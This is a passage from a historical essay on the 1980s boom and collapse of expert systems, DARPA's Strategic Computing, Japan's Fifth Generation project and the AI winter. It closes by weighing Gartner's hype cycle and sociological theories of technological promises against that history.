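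Many developers wanted a Lisp machine as well. Lisp programs build and rearrange lists of symbols, which ordinary processors of the time did slowly. MIT researchers designed a processor for this work, and two companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machine Inc., grew out of the project. DARPA had encouraged the technology since the 1970s. Heilmeier, the director who demanded useful results from AI, cut speech research but promoted Lisp machines. In 1983 DARPA's planners expected the fastest machines to go from 5 million to 50 million instructions per second within three years.

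Russell and Norvig write that the AI industry grew from "a few million dollars in 1980 to billions of dollars in 1988". Their figures include robots, vision systems and specialised hardware, so expert systems account for only part of the growth.

### Japan's Fifth Generation and the campaign in Washington

In October 1981 Japan's trade ministry announced the Fifth Generation project. The name followed from four earlier generations of computers, built in turn from vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and chips with very large numbers of components. According to Roland and Shiman's summary of the announcement, the fifth would be capable of human intelligence, and people would be able to address it in ordinary language. Its designers chose logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. They wanted to build a computer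 around an inference engine, with hardware that could carry out many such inferences at once.

Feigenbaum visited Japan and came back alarmed. In *The Fifth Generation*, his 1983 book with McCorduck, he argued that Japan was about to take over AI, another technology invented in the United States. He called for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future" and told a U.S. House committee that the era of reasoning machines was inevitable. Other computer scientists compared him to Chicken Little, the hen in the folk tale who thinks the sky is falling. Congress took him seriously because Japanese companies had already overtaken American ones in televisions and were gaining quickly in memory chips.

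When Feigenbaum advised Congress on the importance of expert systems, he also had a financial interest, because he owned part of the industry. He recommended DARPA, which had funded him for years, as one of the institutions that should respond to Japan. In 1984 DARPA chose Teknowledge and IntelliCorp to develop general-purpose expert-system tools, with initial contracts worth $1.8 million and $1.3 million. Feigenbaum's alarm may well have been sincere, and Roland and Shiman do not accuse him of impropriety. They think the two companies' proposals were the best DARPA received.

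DARPA's leaders were less worried about Japan. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, and Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, concluded that the Japanese were far behind in AI and on the wrong technical path. Cooper thought the Japanese project's main purpose was machine translation. He later admitted that he nevertheless used the threat "unabashedly" in private conversations with members of Congress. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he said. When Cooper asked for $50 million to start his programme, Anthony Battista, a senior aide on the House Armed Services Committee, complained that DARPA seemed indifferent to Japan and recommended spending substantially more.

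Japan's spending did not justify the alarm. Kahn wrote in a 1982 proposal that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose AI technology, but the Fifth Generation received only around $400 million over ten years. Strategic Computing, the DARPA programme that Cooper sold partly as a reply to it, cost about $1 billion. Both totals include spending on new hardware as well as AI research.

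### What DARPA promised Congress

The Strategic Computing Initiative began as Kahn's attempt to get more money for basic computer research. He believed three technologies were "ripe": microelectronics, computers with many processors working in parallel, and AI. In his first proposal, in September 1982, he asked for $648 million to $730 million over six years and expected no more than one or two military applications in that time. He liked to compare research to the Lewis and Clark expedition, whose leaders could not have described in advance what they would find.

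Cooper did not think Congress would pay for open-ended research, because members and their aides had told him to come back with clear military results. While Kahn was in hospital in 1983, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist newly arrived from Xerox, rewrite the plan with a team of colleagues. It still needed a timetable, which Kahn agreed to provide if the report named no author. He asked specialists around the country what their fields could achieve in five or ten years with enough money. Most were researchers whom DARPA already funded, so the plan's forecasts came largely from people who stood to benefit if Congress believed them.

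The final version, dated 28 October 1983, offered something to each of the armed services. The Army would get a vehicle that could drive itself 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, scout a target and report back. Pilots would get an electronic assistant to help with tasks ranging from monitoring the aircraft's systems to tactics. The Navy would get a system that worked out what enemy forces were doing, suggested strikes, simulated the results and explained its advice. Reagan signed the first year's funding into law on 8 December 1983.

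The plan assumed that the main ideas of AI were sound and that a lack of computing power had held them back. The vehicle, for example, needed an expert system with about 6,500 rules that could apply rules 7,000 times a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied between 50 and 100 a second. DARPA would pay for faster chips, the chips would make new kinds of computer possible, and AI programs would then run fast enough to be useful. Kahn drew the plan as a pyramid, with chips near the bottom and intelligent machines at the top.

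The assumption was partly right, since slow computers were a real obstacle for a vehicle that had to interpret camera images while moving. But faster machines could not solve two other problems. The first was Lighthill's combinatorial explosion. With ten possible actions at each step, a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further ahead in the same time. The second was the supply of rules. At Mycin's pace, 6,500 rules would take about 270 person-years to collect, and the 20,000 that the planners wanted for the naval system would take more than 800. Shells had made the work faster, and DARPA was paying for research on faster ways to collect knowledge, but the planners were counting on results that nobody had yet achieved. They had admitted in an earlier draft that success depended on "technological breakthroughs".

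The schedule was also a problem, because the engineers designing the vehicle had to start before the new chips, computers and software existed. They could either wait or use existing parts, but using existing parts would not test the idea behind the pyramid.

Two senior computer engineers objected in a report for the Pentagon's Defense Science Board, but it appeared in December 1984, a year after Congress had approved the money. Frederick Brooks had led the software work for IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett had helped to develop America's computerised air-defence system. Both doubted that AI was as ready as DARPA said. Brooks feared that the programme would waste "a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were either not yet ready to be solved or too artificial to matter.

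Many other computer scientists doubted the promises but welcomed the money. One participant said at a conference in 1985 that Strategic Computing was already a success: "We've got the money." The funding came on top of existing budgets, so nobody had to lose a grant, and the annual budget of the DARPA manager responsible for most AI research roughly tripled, from $14 million to $44 million. The programme could be seen as basic research by Kahn's supporters and as a source of robot vehicles and an answer to Japan by members of Congress.

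### Alvey, ESPRIT, MCC and Cyc

European governments reacted to the same fear. Britain launched the Alvey programme in 1983, and in 1984 the European Community launched ESPRIT, a research programme shared among its member countries. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that politicians widely believed leadership in computing would soon matter more to a country's prosperity than traditional manufacturing. Russell and Norvig say that the Alvey report restored the AI funding that the British government had cut after Lighthill's review ten years before. Both programmes covered more than AI, however, so their launch is stronger evidence of anxiety over computing in general than of belief in intelligent machines.

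American companies organised their own response. In early 1982 William Norris, the chairman of the computer maker Control Data, invited 18 industry leaders to a meeting in Florida, where they agreed to form the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). It opened in September 1983 with 19 members. Companies paid $150,000 to join, a fee that later rose to $1 million, and then chose which research programmes to support. Such cooperation risked breaking antitrust law, so in 1984 Congress reduced the damages that these ventures could face.

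MCC housed Cyc, one of the most ambitious AI projects of the decade. Its leader, Douglas Lenat, thought that expert systems failed on unforeseen cases because they lacked the everyday knowledge that people take for granted. For example, a program that contains only four rules about starting cars has no information about what a car is for. Lenat wanted to write down an encyclopedia's worth of such knowledge in a form that a computer could reason with, and estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years. He hoped the system could then learn the rest by reading books and newspapers.

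Haigh writes that Lenat received 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC. That figure is probably too high for Cyc alone, because Roland and Shiman put the total investment in MCC at $300 million over its first eight years. That money also paid for research on chip packaging, software and computer design.

### Whether the boom was about AGI

Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow commercial products, and few people expected human-level machines soon. He quotes Crevier, who recalled that general AI might still have been many years away, but programs that captured an expert's decisions on a narrow task seemed close. A 1984 article in *Fortune* called expert systems the biggest technology craze since genetic engineering, but said they had no more claim to intelligence than many conventional programs. It reported that Minsky and his fellow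 AI researcher Roger Schank thought the techniques were about 20 years old and had become practical only because computing power was cheaper.

Muehlhauser also looked at a collection of 65 published forecasts of HLMI or something similar. Only three date from between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three extended trends in computer power until they reached an estimate of the brain's, and none depended on the success of expert systems. But Muehlhauser warns that the collection draws heavily on a few groups of people and may be badly biased, which weakens this evidence. Its compilers could easily have missed forecasts from Japanese officials or company founders.

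Some statements from the period did refer to human-like intelligence. Japan's ministry announced machines with human intelligence, and Feigenbaum told Congress that reasoning machines were inevitable. Kahn's first proposal described the main challenge as using AI to "model human capabilities". In 1982 *Fortune* asked whether researchers were on the threshold of a breakthrough to "genuine intelligence". Muehlhauser dismisses that opening as a hook, since most of the article is about how hard it was to make even simple programs work. The article also quotes Patrick Winston, the head of MIT's AI laboratory, who said that researchers short of funding had once been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" and feared it would happen again. His remark supports Moravec's account of how promises to DARPA grew in the 1970s.

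Muehlhauser is probably right about the commercial boom. Digital bought a program to configure computers, and would have done so whether or not anyone believed in AGI. The government programmes are harder to classify, because their sponsors talked about thinking machines but asked for money to build specific systems. A self-driving scout, a pilot's assistant and a naval planning system would have been remarkable in 1993, but none could have done most intellectual work. Cyc came closest to a real attempt at AGI, since Lenat wanted a system that could go on to learn about any subject by itself.

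## How the boom collapsed between 1987 and 1993, and what the collapse left behind

In 1984 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held its annual meeting in Austin, Texas, and companies filled it with sales booths and tutorials. One session, "The Dark Ages of AI", was about what would happen if customers were disappointed. Drew McDermott opened it by describing his worst case, in which AI would generally collapse within five years, though he did not expect even a milder version to happen.

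According to the transcript by McDermott and colleagues, McDermott attributed the phrase "AI winter" to "some" people rather than claiming it as his own, and said that someone had asked him whether "nuclear winter" meant a cut in funding for nuclear weapons. Later writers have often linked the idea to Minsky instead. Wilson's *NLP Meets the World* (2025) follows Crevier's history in crediting Schank and Minsky with identifying a winter in the 1970s. Minsky was not on the 1984 panel, though many summaries put him there. His name comes up only because panellist Mitchell Waldrop of *Science* magazine had met him at a seminar that week.

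### What the panel expected

The panellists disagreed about whose disappointment would matter. Schank, who taught at Yale and had just started a company, thought the press was "completely and utterly irrelevant". He worried about large companies such as Exxon, Xerox and Texas Instruments, which were setting up AI groups faster than universities could train people for them. Many of the new staff had only read a book or two on the subject. Schank expected that when these groups produced less than promised, the companies' presidents would complain to officials around the Secretary of Defense, and that the complaints would damage AI research in general.

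John McDermott, who had built XCON, doubted that disappointed customers would turn against AI. He said they might misjudge which tasks the programs could do, how much training their builders needed, how many projects would succeed, and how often a finished program would be wrong. In each case he thought the customer would learn from the mistake and carry on. But when an audience member asked for successful expert systems other than his own, he named several and admitted he did not know how much their owners used them.

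Ronald Ohlander, who managed AI research at DARPA, predicted "a lot of failure" and a shakeout among the makers of AI computers and expert systems. He thought a few important successes would keep the government interested and its funding steady or growing. When asked whether DARPA might abandon a field again, as it had abandoned speech understanding in the 1970s, he put the chances at "nil".

B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University expected an "AI dusk", in which the bubble shrank without bursting. He feared that people would blame AI for the failures of builders who had never learned to analyse a body of knowledge. He also described a nightmare in which a DARPA official stamped "Failure" on one project after another. (He later complained that the magazine had garbled his remarks.)

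### Lisp machines and the software companies

The collapse began with the Lisp machine. Its processor suited one programming language, so its makers sold mainly to AI groups. Makers of general workstations sold to engineers of every kind, so they could spread the cost of a faster processor over many more customers. By the late 1980s, general workstations, especially those from Sun Microsystems, were powerful enough that few people still wanted to pay for special hardware. The market for Lisp machines, which according to the National Research Council had depended heavily on Strategic Computing, collapsed.

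Expert-system software outlived the Lisp machines. By 1992 buyers could choose from 29 shells for IBM-type personal computers, 11 for the Macintosh, 12 for mainframes and four for Unix machines. Cheaper computers ruined one part of the AI industry but let many more people use its programs. In Wilson's summary, the AI researcher James Hendler nevertheless counts cheap hardware among the causes of the winter, because it upset the balance of power in research.

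The software companies also had problems. DARPA had hired Teknowledge and IntelliCorp to build general-purpose tools that other contractors were to use for the vehicle, the pilot's assistant and the naval system. Teknowledge's tool, ABE, was supposed to let different kinds of expert system work together on different computers. It arrived late and did less than planned. It was also written in Lisp. General Motors, one of Teknowledge's main investors, wanted its expert systems in C, which ran on ordinary computers. Roland and Shiman report that DARPA's second contract did not allow Teknowledge to spend the money on translating ABE into C.

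IntelliCorp's lead researcher, Richard Fikes, left for Stanford in October 1987. His former colleagues each worked on their own part of the tool, and nobody made the parts work together. IntelliCorp and Teknowledge both survived by building custom systems for individual clients, although Teknowledge had to merge with another firm in 1989. Most of the startups founded around the same time closed.

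McDermott had also imagined Texas Instruments and Schlumberger losing interest. Many companies did give up their AI groups, but some stayed interested. Texas Instruments held 42 AI-related patents by 1997, making it one of the 20 largest holders, though some may predate the slump.

### Why expert systems were hard to keep

Companies that bought expert systems to replace scarce specialists soon needed new specialists to maintain them. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that by 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems and their rules. Digital could probably afford them. Even at $100,000 each, a deliberately high guess, they would have cost about $6 million a year, while the company claimed savings of $40 million from XCON and a related system. A company with one modest program could not spread the cost this way, and the boom had driven up wages for anyone who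 could do the work.

The need for maintenance came partly from what McCarthy called the brittleness of expert systems. A small change in what people knew, or in how they did a job, could make a program obsolete. A human specialist who hears about a new part or regulation can usually work out which habits to change, but an expert system goes on applying its old rules until somebody finds the ones that no longer hold. The more rules a system has, the harder it is to predict the effect of changing one.

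These difficulties help explain why another new kind of software, the relational database, succeeded in the same years. A relational database stores information in linked tables and lets users retrieve it by describing what they want. Haigh points out in Communications of the ACM that relational databases and expert systems both began as bold ideas that many people thought impractical. Researchers in both fields then built impressive prototypes, won Turing Awards (the highest honour in computer science) and sold the technology through startups with close ties to universities. But relational databases became standard in large companies, and Oracle, the best-known supplier, became one of the world's most successful businesses.

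Haigh argues that most companies could not build up the skills to use expert systems well. Shells also left their buyers with much more work than relational databases did. A bank could fill a database with records it already kept, and its staff could update them as part of their normal jobs. To use a shell, the bank had to find its best loan officer, turn that person's judgement into rules, and revise the rules whenever lending practice changed. Expert systems failed commercially because most buyers got too little value from them to cover the cost of keeping them up to date. Ambitious promises alone do not explain the collapse, since relational databases also began with claims that many people doubted.

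### The vehicle and the cuts at DARPA

DARPA's autonomous vehicle was improving when the agency abandoned it. In the summer of 1987, a team from Hughes Aircraft used it for the first cross-country drive in which a vehicle chose its own route using a digital map and its sensors. It steered around gullies, bushes and rocks. In a road test that November, it averaged 14 kilometres an hour and avoided plastic dustbins that the engineers had put in its way. DARPA had promised Congress a vehicle that could cross open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour.

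The next day a group of DARPA officials and researchers met at the test site near Denver to review the programme. Takeo Kanade, a vision specialist at Carnegie Mellon, praised the engineers at Martin Marietta, the contractor, but thought they spent too much time finding existing techniques to get them through the next demonstration. This left them little time to try the new methods that the programme was paying universities to invent. DARPA then dropped the schedule of milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed, which few researchers used. The Army had never shown much interest, and one officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the programme in April 1988.

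Strategic Computing spent $1 billion, but the first phase of its most famous failure, the vehicle programme, cost only a little over $13 million. A less famous part of Strategic Computing worked well. By 1987 the Navy's Pacific headquarters was using an expert system to track which ships were ready for service, and it did in 90 minutes what took the staff about 15 hours. Naval officers had set the requirements and tested each version on the data that came into their headquarters, while the people who built the vehicle had no customer to do this.

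The first large cuts came mainly from pressure on the federal budget and new priorities at DARPA, rather than from the results of AI research. In December 1985 Congress and President Reagan agreed on a law that cut spending automatically to balance the budget. Reagan exempted military pay and his missile-defence programme, so the rest of the Pentagon had to absorb their share of the cuts. Between January and July 1986 the combined budget of DARPA's two main computing offices fell from $244.5 million to $169.4 million. Carnegie Mellon, which had hoped for up to five experimental vehicles, got one. DARPA's new leaders also had other priorities, and in 1987 they spent $100 million on a plane that was supposed to fly to the edge of space, almost as much as on all of Strategic Computing.

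Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, later decided to cut AI in particular, after taking over the computing office in the autumn of 1987. Schwartz believed that AI was possible in principle, but that its methods stopped working as problems grew and that more money would not produce the missing ideas. He compared the effort to rowing to the moon. In a 1987 encyclopedia article, he had argued that expert systems succeeded through clever programming for narrow tasks, not through any general principle of intelligence. If he was right, the methods of the time could not produce the general-purpose tool that DARPA was paying for.

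Fikes recalled that on one visit to California, Schwartz sat at one end of a hotel dining hall while each contractor stood at the other and had no more than 15 minutes to justify its funding. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon showed him three years of measurements of their progress in speech, driving and language, and he replied that he "didn't see any new ideas". Despite his cuts, he gave more money to speech recognition and to Carnegie Mellon's vehicle, and he started new work on neural networks and machine learning.

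Schank had been right that trouble in the companies would hurt AI at the Pentagon, but this did not require complaints from company presidents. According to Roland and Shiman, the collapse of the Lisp machine market and the slow progress of the startups changed the mood in the computer industry, and a new official had independent reasons to share it. Hendler also blames American government funding cuts in the 1970s, which he thinks took five to ten years to be fully felt, as existing projects ran out. This is hard to reconcile with federal spending on AI, which nearly tripled from $57 million in 1984 to $159 million in 1988, even without Strategic Computing, so new projects were replacing the old ones long before the slump.

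Strategic Computing continued until 30 June 1993, but its goals changed. Schwartz and his successors moved its money towards fast parallel computers for scientific problems such as predicting the weather, and in 1991 Congress passed a law to support that work. Roland and Shiman write that when the programme ended, "only the accountants noticed". By then DARPA had spent $1,000,417,775.68, almost exactly the billion dollars it had planned in 1983.

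### The end of the Fifth Generation

McDermott's worst case was least accurate about Japan. The country's trade ministry stayed in computing and supported the Fifth Generation project for the full ten years. The project's designers had made much the same bet as the Lisp machine makers, that AI would need computers built for one style of programming, but Japanese manufacturers saw no market for such machines. In June 1992 the *New York Times* reported that the ministry was willing to give the project's software away to anyone, including foreigners.

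Roland and Shiman conclude that the project strengthened Japanese computing but did not put it ahead of America's, and that the American lead in AI and software grew during those ten years. They doubt that Strategic Computing deserves most of the credit, because American companies and other government programmes also contributed, and because some of Strategic Computing's own supporters thought the Japanese had chosen the wrong path from the start.

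### How deep the slump was

The totals for federal spending on AI do not show a slump before 1988, the last year they cover. But they are a poor measure of spending on AI research, because they count the whole of Strategic Computing, including its work on chips and parallel computers. In 1987 the programme's research on speech, language, vision and expert systems received about $23 million of its $102 million. The totals could therefore rise even if funding for AI research fell.

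The narrower measures below give a better picture. The budget figures come from Roland and Shiman and the National Research Council. The data on book mentions and Turing Awards come from Haigh's Communications of the ACM column on the collapse, and the attendance figures come from another of his columns in the same magazine.

| Measure | Change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI and robotics in DARPA's computing office | $47 million in 1987 to under $31 million in 1989 | Covers one office, which got back much of its money for basic AI in 1991 |
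| DARPA research on expert systems | $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million in 1990 | A small programme; speech research gained money |
| DARPA budget line that included basic AI | $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996 | Included other subjects and left out applied AI |
| Attendance at AI conferences | Peak in 1986, low point around 1999, full recovery in the early 2010s | Includes people who came to buy and sell |
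| Mentions of AI in English-language books | Down by more than two-thirds from the peak by 2010 | Counts the name, not the research |
| Turing Awards for AI | Two winners in 1994, none from 1995 to 2010 | Very few awards, often for much older work |

DARPA cut its AI budget sharply, by about a third in two years, but this was far from McDermott's picture of a field in which nobody could get money. In 1995 the agency was still spending about $60 million a year on a programme for intelligent systems and software, although that covered more than AI. The fall in interest was deeper than the cuts of the late 1980s and lasted much longer.

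American politicians remained interested in computing after 1990, but in areas other than AI. President Clinton and Vice President Gore wanted to connect people through the Internet and put a computer in every classroom, and in 1993 they shifted federal computing policy towards communications. The public kept some interest in intelligent machines, and almost every major American newspaper and news programme covered Deep Blue's match against Kasparov in 1997. But that attention was for a single event and did not reverse the decline in attendance or in book mentions.

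AI gained ground in university teaching as the companies lost interest. The ACM's model curriculum of 1968 had treated it as an advanced option. In 1988 a task force named AI and robotics as one of nine core areas of computer science, and by 1991 the ACM recommended it for every student, though for only nine hours of lectures. Haigh, who studied at Manchester in the early 1990s, remembers a department with four AI lecturers and a well-established set of methods to teach. AI research also kept growing in South Korea, and other countries may have escaped the slump unnoticed because English-language histories have concentrated heavily on the United States and Britain.

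### What survived, and under what names

Speech recognition was the clearest success of Strategic Computing. Researchers divided spoken English into 48 basic sounds, plus silence, and used statistical models to estimate which sounds a speaker had made. Some words, such as "right" and "write", sound the same, so the programs also used counts of which words tend to follow one another. If "turn right" was common in those counts and "turn write" was rare, the program chose "turn right". By the end of the programme, such systems could recognise continuous speech from any speaker in moderate background noise, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the size Lawrence Roberts had originally wanted in 1971.

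These methods reached the public within a few years. Dragon Systems, which began receiving DARPA contracts in 1986, sold a dictation program in 1990 that required users to pause between words, and by 1997 it had one that recognised continuous speech. The brokerage firm Charles Schwab used DARPA-funded technology for a telephone service that recognised the names of 13,000 securities.

Military planning was another success. According to Russell and Norvig's textbook, American forces used an AI program called DART to schedule transport during the Gulf crisis of 1991, for up to 50,000 vehicles, people and pieces of cargo at a time. DARPA said that this one program had more than repaid the agency's 30 years of investment in AI, though it had an obvious interest in saying so.

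Carnegie Mellon continued its own vehicle project after DARPA cancelled Martin Marietta's, and by the mid-1990s it had built five vehicles. One reached 62 miles an hour on a highway using neural networks, which the planners of Strategic Computing had largely ignored. Expert systems also stayed in use. A 1997 review estimated that there were more than 12,000, not counting those inside other software.

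Much of this work no longer went by the name of AI. At the 1984 panel, at the height of the boom and three years before the crash made the name a liability, a man from a large company said that his group was already "trying to drop the term 'AI'" and to talk about "knowledge systems" so as not to raise expectations. Neural network researchers had a different reason to avoid the name. Most of their colleagues took AI to mean symbolic AI, and the leading textbooks barely mentioned anything else. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed learning from random networks in two sentences. This is partly why people who worked on such methods preferred names such as machine learning.

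Some AI researchers stopped calling their own successes AI. Keith Uncapher, a research director who worked closely with DARPA, told Roland and Shiman that he had often urged Allen Newell to apply AI to something practical. Newell eventually joined a project to help run the work below decks on an aircraft carrier. When Uncapher asked how much AI the system contained, Newell answered "none". In 1984, Schank had similarly described commercial products as "derivatives" of AI that people should not confuse with the real thing. This habit of not counting something as AI once it works is often called the AI effect.

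The AI effect makes the record look worse than it was, because many of the successes are no longer called AI, while the failures still are. Someone searching the mid-1990s press for "artificial intelligence" would find the cancelled vehicle and the ruined Lisp machine companies, but could easily miss the dictation programs and cheque readers. Microsoft's Office 97 included an assistant that used probabilities to guess when a user needed help, but few users probably thought of it as a product of AI research. The National Research Council found that most of AI's commercial successes were hidden in this way inside larger programs.

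The statistical methods behind speech recognition came largely from mathematicians and engineers, many of whom did not consider themselves AI researchers. Counting all their work as AI would overcorrect, because it would credit the field with ideas that AI researchers had borrowed and in some cases resisted.

Relabelling also does not explain the failure to build a general-purpose expert system. DARPA's planners had wanted one with 30,000 rules. In 1987 Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led the work at Teknowledge, described the goal as 10,000 rules or more. In 1992 he wrote that the field still had no theory of how to make such systems larger without making them harder to understand. A year later he concluded that the existing technology had "no hope of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence".

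## Theories of hype and how well they fit the record

Expert systems rose and fell within about ten years, and other technologies have had similar histories. The best-known general account of this pattern is the hype cycle, which Gartner introduced in 1995 to help companies decide when to adopt a new technology. Sociologists instead focus on how a promise binds both the people who make it and the people who pay for it. A related idea, the certainty trough, concerns who believes the promise most firmly.

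### Gartner's curve

The chart shows a single curve over time that rises steeply to a peak, drops into a trough, and then climbs slowly to a plateau. Gartner divides it into five phases. In the innovation trigger, a breakthrough or demonstration brings publicity, often before anyone has a usable product. At the peak of inflated expectations, there are some success stories and many failures. In the trough of disillusionment, interest falls, some suppliers close, and investors keep investing only if the survivors improve their products. On the slope of enlightenment, companies learn what the technology is good for, and suppliers release second and third versions. Mainstream use begins at the plateau of productivity.

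In *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, a guide for the firm's clients, Linden and Fenn (2003) attribute the curve's first rise to media speculation, at a stage when almost nobody uses the technology and the products work badly. They attribute the second rise to better performance and wider use. Adoption is often well below 5 per cent of the potential market when the second rise starts, and reaches about 30 per cent as the plateau begins. A normal technology takes five to eight years to complete the curve, a fast one two to four years, and a slow one a decade or two.

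The vertical axis is harder to interpret. Linden and Fenn label it "visibility", while later versions of the chart label it "expectations", and the two can move in opposite directions. When the BBC broadcast the debate over Lighthill's report in 1973, AI became more visible in Britain, but many viewers probably came away expecting less of it. The axis also has no units. Linden and Fenn explain that each technology has its own scale, so two technologies at the same height may have received very different amounts of publicity.

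Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve by consensus about its hype and maturity. They place young technologies, on the left side, mostly by hype, and older ones, on the right, mostly by performance and adoption. A technology that climbs the slope on the right has therefore matured in the analysts' opinion, but its climb does not show that public enthusiasm has recovered.

### How many technologies follow the curve

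Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined 46 technologies on Gartner's charts for energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009. For three of them (tidal power, solar panels, and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it), they compared the charts with counts of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticised the method and advised Gartner to base it on a mathematical model, so that analysts could calculate a technology's position on the curve instead of negotiating it. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, again found that Gartner's reports were inconsistent with the model, but they studied the same 46 technologies, so their study does not independently confirm the first. Both studies also cover only one industry over seven years, which is too short for a slow technology to complete the curve.

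*Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, from The Economist, estimates the share of technologies that complete the curve. It collects Gartner's past placements and extends an earlier review by the venture capitalist Michael Mullany, which Machine Learning Times reprinted as *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). It finds that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through disappointment to widespread use, and that about six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not come back. If both figures describe the same set of technologies, about two in ten of the whole set enter the trough and recover, and three in ten enter it and do not. The other half never enter it.

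These shares are rough because they depend heavily on Gartner's own charts, and technologies come and go on the charts for unclear reasons. The writer David Gerard, a critic of the model, points out that the smartphone appeared on the slope in 2006, apparently without ever having been at the peak. A technology that disappears from the charts may have failed, become part of another product, or been renamed.

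Some technologies move backwards on the chart. Gartner had cloud AI services, which companies rent over the Internet, on the slope in 2023 and at the bottom of the trough in 2024, according to THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024). Gartner attributed this to the many new generative AI services that had come onto the market and to customers' problems with capacity, reliability and cost. The category therefore covered a different set of products in 2024 than it had the year before.

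Linden and Fenn had already listed many exceptions. "Fast-track" technologies such as text messaging skip the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies go through the cycle repeatedly, "ghosts" stay in the trough for a long time, and others become extinct before they reach the plateau or survive only in niches. They class AI as a phoenix and list expert systems among the technologies that shrank to niches. Each description may be accurate, but a model with so many exceptions can fit almost any history.

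### How a promise becomes a requirement

The sociology of expectations explains hype without assuming that it follows a curve. Harro van Lente, a Dutch sociologist of technology, set out its central mechanism in *Promising Technology* (1993). Researchers claim that a technology could do something valuable. If officials and companies accept the claim, they put it on their agendas, and the promise becomes a requirement. Somebody now has to do the work and can ask for money to do it. For a while, the funder also protects the researchers from the demands customers would make of a finished product. In return, the researchers have to show progress towards what they promised, and if they fail, their next promise is less credible.

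Later work explains how an expectation spreads and why it can collapse. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, summarise research by Kornelia Konrad, who found that people come to take a widely shared expectation for granted. Such an expectation gives people who have little else in common a reason to work together, and a company that ignores it risks looking backward. It can collapse when related projects produce bad results, a rival technology looks better, or financial markets fall. Nik Brown and Mike Michael wrote in 2003 that people use their memories of old promises when they argue about new ones. Patrick Winston did this in 1982, when he warned that AI researchers had once been locked into exaggeration and might be again.

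*Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey 2018) applies similar ideas to American AI. When Simon and Allen Newell published their ten-year forecasts in 1958, the mathematician Richard Bellman objected that such statements were "magnificent" but "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell replied that they were acting responsibly, because they wanted "some intellectual leaders in our society" to prepare for developments only ten years away. They meant the forecasts to change what people did, which fits the theory. Garvey also credits the forecasts with persuading ARPA to fund AI at unprecedented levels. This claim is less convincing, because Licklider's own forecasts were much more cautious.

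Garvey's most useful addition is that a threat can serve the same purpose as a promise. In an invited speech in Tokyo in October 1981, Feigenbaum praised the Fifth Generation project and called for more international cooperation. Back in the United States, he toured computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it. An official who no longer believed American researchers' promises might still worry that Japan would fulfil them. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, pointed out in 1983 that the Japanese were aiming for nearly the same things that Simon and Newell had said in 1958 were close.

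Failure damaged some people's credibility more than others'. American computer scientists called the Fifth Generation a failure, but by Garvey's account nobody judged the Western programmes set up in response as strictly. Roland and Shiman's critical history of Strategic Computing is an exception, though it appeared nine years after the programme ended.

### Who is most certain

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at Edinburgh, described the certainty trough in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of nuclear missile guidance. The engineers who produced the figures for a missile's accuracy doubted them because they knew what the figures assumed. For example, test missiles did not fly the routes they would take in a war. People who opposed the missiles, or preferred bombers, also doubted the figures. The most confident people were committed to the missile programme but got the figures from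 somebody else. The trough is named after the dip this group makes in the middle of a graph of uncertainty against distance from the research.

The people closest to the work are not always so doubtful. In a 2005 study of climate modelling, the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen found that some modellers had grown attached to their own models, and that scientists who worked mainly with observations could be quicker to see the models' faults.

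### Expert systems and neural networks

The table sets the two histories against Gartner's phases.

| Phase | Expert systems | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation trigger | Mycin in the 1970s, XCON in 1980 | The Navy's presentation of the perceptron in 1958 |
| Peak | About 1983 to 1986, with some systems already in daily use | From 1958 into the 1960s, with no products; a smaller revival after 1986 |
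| Trough | From 1987 | From 1969 to the mid-1980s; then marginal again until 2012 |
| Slope | Cheaper shells; more than 12,000 systems in use by 1997 | Cheque readers in 1996 |
| Plateau | Niches, or parts of other software | After 2012 |

Expert systems fit the first half of the curve well. But Gartner drew the curve in 1995, after the collapse, so it can only describe the episode in hindsight. The fit with the second half is less clear, because companies kept using expert systems while public interest in them did not return. According to Wilson, the AI researcher James Hendler thinks AI researchers were partly responsible because they "disowned" expert systems that were successful in industry and turned to topics where there had been less progress. If he is right, the trough partly reflects which work researchers chose to take credit for.

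Van Lente's theory explains what happened at DARPA better than what happened at the companies. DARPA turned researchers' forecasts into deadlines for its contractors, and the vehicle's engineers ended up working towards the next demonstration instead of trying new methods. The theory predicts this kind of pressure when a promise becomes a requirement. The theory's last step fits less well, because the first large cuts at DARPA came from a law to balance the federal budget, not from a loss of faith in AI. Most companies gave up expert systems because they cost too much to maintain, which can be explained without a theory of expectations.

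The certainty trough fits several people. At the 1984 panel, the researchers Drew McDermott and Roger Schank were worried, while Ronald Ohlander, a DARPA manager, was sure that his agency would not abandon AI. Brooks and Everett, the engineers from outside AI, had doubts too. Feigenbaum is the exception, because he was as close to the research as anyone and sounded the most certain. He was also asking Congress for money, and researchers in that position may promise more than they believe, as Moravec said of the 1970s. However, a defender of the theory could dismiss any confident researcher this way, so public statements are a poor test of it.

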